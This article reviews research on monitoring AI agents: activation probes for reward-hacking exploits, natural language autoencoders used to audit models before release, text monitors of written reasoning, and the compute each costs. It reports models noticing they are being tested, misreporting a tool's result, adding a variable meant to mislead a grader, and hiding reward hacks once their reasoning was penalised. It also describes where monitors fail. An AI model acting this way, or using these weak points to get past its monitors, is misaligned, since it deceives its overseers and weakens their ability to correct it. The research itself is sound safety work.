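Context helped a lot in predicting bad actions in general. But that label includes invalid and counterproductive moves, which there is little reason to expect a reward-hacking score to predict. For exploits, the activation score alone had the highest AUROC, and adding everything else improved average precision by only 0.002. The prediction results therefore support the need for context less clearly than the comparison between versions does.

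The 0.769 may be partly due to differences between versions. Mix50 accounts for about 137 of the 184 exploits but only 8% of the steps, so a predictor that only recognised Mix50 would have an AUROC of about 0.84. Within Mix50, the activation score reached 0.834 at one reasoning length, but this was the best of several settings and was based on only 39 exploits.

Even if we accept the 0.769, most flags would be wrong. Flagging the 20% of steps with the highest activation-based risk would catch 68% of the exploits, but only about 125 of the 1,464 flags, or roughly one in 12, would be right.

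### Turning hidden states into text

A probe answers only the question that its labels define, so an overseer has to know in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that produces a written description of a hidden state without a question. It uses two modified copies of the model under study:

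1. The verbaliser receives one hidden state in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
2. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original hidden state.
3. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate, and trains the reconstructor to reduce its error.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

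FVE = 1 − (average squared reconstruction error) / (average squared distance from the mean hidden state)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Both copies are first trained on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which brings the FVE to between 0.3 and 0.4. The finished systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that the descriptions also became more informative as reconstruction improved.

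The training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, and many descriptions contain false details. When the text is about Korean historical records, for instance, a description may name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims were more often right when they were about broad themes rather than specifics, or when they recurred across several tokens. They could check only claims about the text, so the error rate for claims about what the model is thinking remains unknown.

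Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the transcript the researchers show, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. The descriptions of its hidden states included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

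To measure how common this was, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and had a language model grade the description of each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness of a test if any description did. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. In transcripts from Anthropic's own use of its coding tool, two out of 50 (4%) showed awareness, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

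The absolute rates are hard to interpret because the method flags a transcript if any one of 50 descriptions indicates awareness. If it wrongly found awareness in 0.1% of descriptions, it would flag about 5% of transcripts. It can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model stated it in its written reasoning, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

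They checked the measure in two further ways. Steering the model towards or away from a representation of being tested moved measured awareness in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic lowered measured awareness or left it unchanged.

These checks show that the descriptions respond to information about tests, but they don't establish that the model believes it is being tested. One description graded as an example of awareness has the model working through a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a science benchmark). That could mean only that the model recognised the style of the question, and a more realistic rewrite would remove that style too.

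Another experiment tested more directly whether the content of such descriptions affects the model's behavior. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its prompt contained code that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions of the model's hidden states, converted both versions back into hidden states and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector.

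In a case similar to the failed tap, the audit's researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the result and didn't mention the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool, and references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. A separate method for tracing influences inside the model also showed that the early answer outweighed the tool's result. The user got the right number but an inaccurate account of what the tool had returned. A monitor comparing the answer with the tool's output would also have caught the mismatch.

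The audit of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, found a clearer attempt to mislead. The model had instructions to avoid macros but used one and added a variable indicating that it hadn't. According to the descriptions, the variable was meant to mislead a grader. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

### Monitors that read text

Most current monitors read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. Text monitors need no access to hidden states, and people can check the passages that led to a flag. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors with access to written reasoning outperform those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. Fayyazi and colleagues found that text monitors can predict a forbidden action as well as probes once the agent has written out its plan.

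Hidden states are more useful to a monitor when the text leaves something out. *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends monitoring written reasoning but warns that the ability to do so may be fragile. The paper asks developers to consider how their decisions affect that ability.

A training run at Google shows one way monitoring can break down. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The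 share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, and mentioned ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack would have caught 89% of all hacks at the start and 64% at the end. The 61% drop in the use of hacking terms may therefore exaggerate the loss for a monitor that reads for meaning, though one that searched for particular words would do much worse.

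Google didn't use this small run for any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

A probe might still detect a shortcut that the model no longer mentions, but Google's figures don't show whether it would. The closest evidence comes from Fayyazi and colleagues, who told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. For those agents, the probe predicted false reports much better than the text monitor but only slightly better than word counts. Monitors that read internals can also weaken when developers optimise models against them.

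The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats both kinds of monitor as part of the broader question of monitorability. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well overseers can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. On this definition, a probe that works well in a laboratory doesn't make an agent monitorable if the overseer can't interpret the probe's readings in use. AISI also cautions that it is poorly understood how well many monitoring techniques work and what their limits are.

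The properties that make monitoring possible may also be weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked these properties in AISI's pre-release tests of frontier models. They found that many were declining, some faster than they had expected.

### What monitoring costs

Probes take very little compute to run. Fayyazi and colleagues estimate that theirs used about 10⁻⁸ as much compute as the agent, and a billionth as much as a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning. By these estimates, the text monitor used roughly ten times as much compute as the agent.

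Text monitors can add much less overhead than that. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, used a language model to check whether an agent was looping, drifting or stuck. It ran after every second step, read the three latest steps and wrote at most 80 tokens, adding 10% to 12% to the compute. Their probe added no measurable overhead. But the study is better evidence about overhead than about accuracy, because they trained the probe on only 35 examples with approximate labels and chose the best of four layers using the same score they reported, an AUROC of 0.840.

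A text monitor would use less compute if it checked only the actions the probe flagged. In the example with 50 forbidden actions, the probe flags 140 of 1,000 actions, or 14%. If the compute per check stayed the same, a text monitor that adds 11% to the agent's compute when it reads everything would add about 1.5%. One that uses ten times the agent's compute when it reads everything would still use 1.4 times the agent's compute.

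Natural language autoencoders need far more compute per reading than probes. Each description requires a model as large as the one under study to write up to about 500 tokens, so the 50 descriptions in Anthropic's test could total up to 25,000 tokens per transcript. That may be acceptable in an audit before release, but it would be a lot to run for every action a working agent takes.

Building a probe takes work beyond what is needed to run it. Fayyazi and colleagues' benchmark contains more than 200,000 episodes, and the EviGate results suggest that a probe needs examples from the agent's own runs. An overseer also needs access to the agent's hidden states, and companies that use a closed model such as Jev don't have that access.
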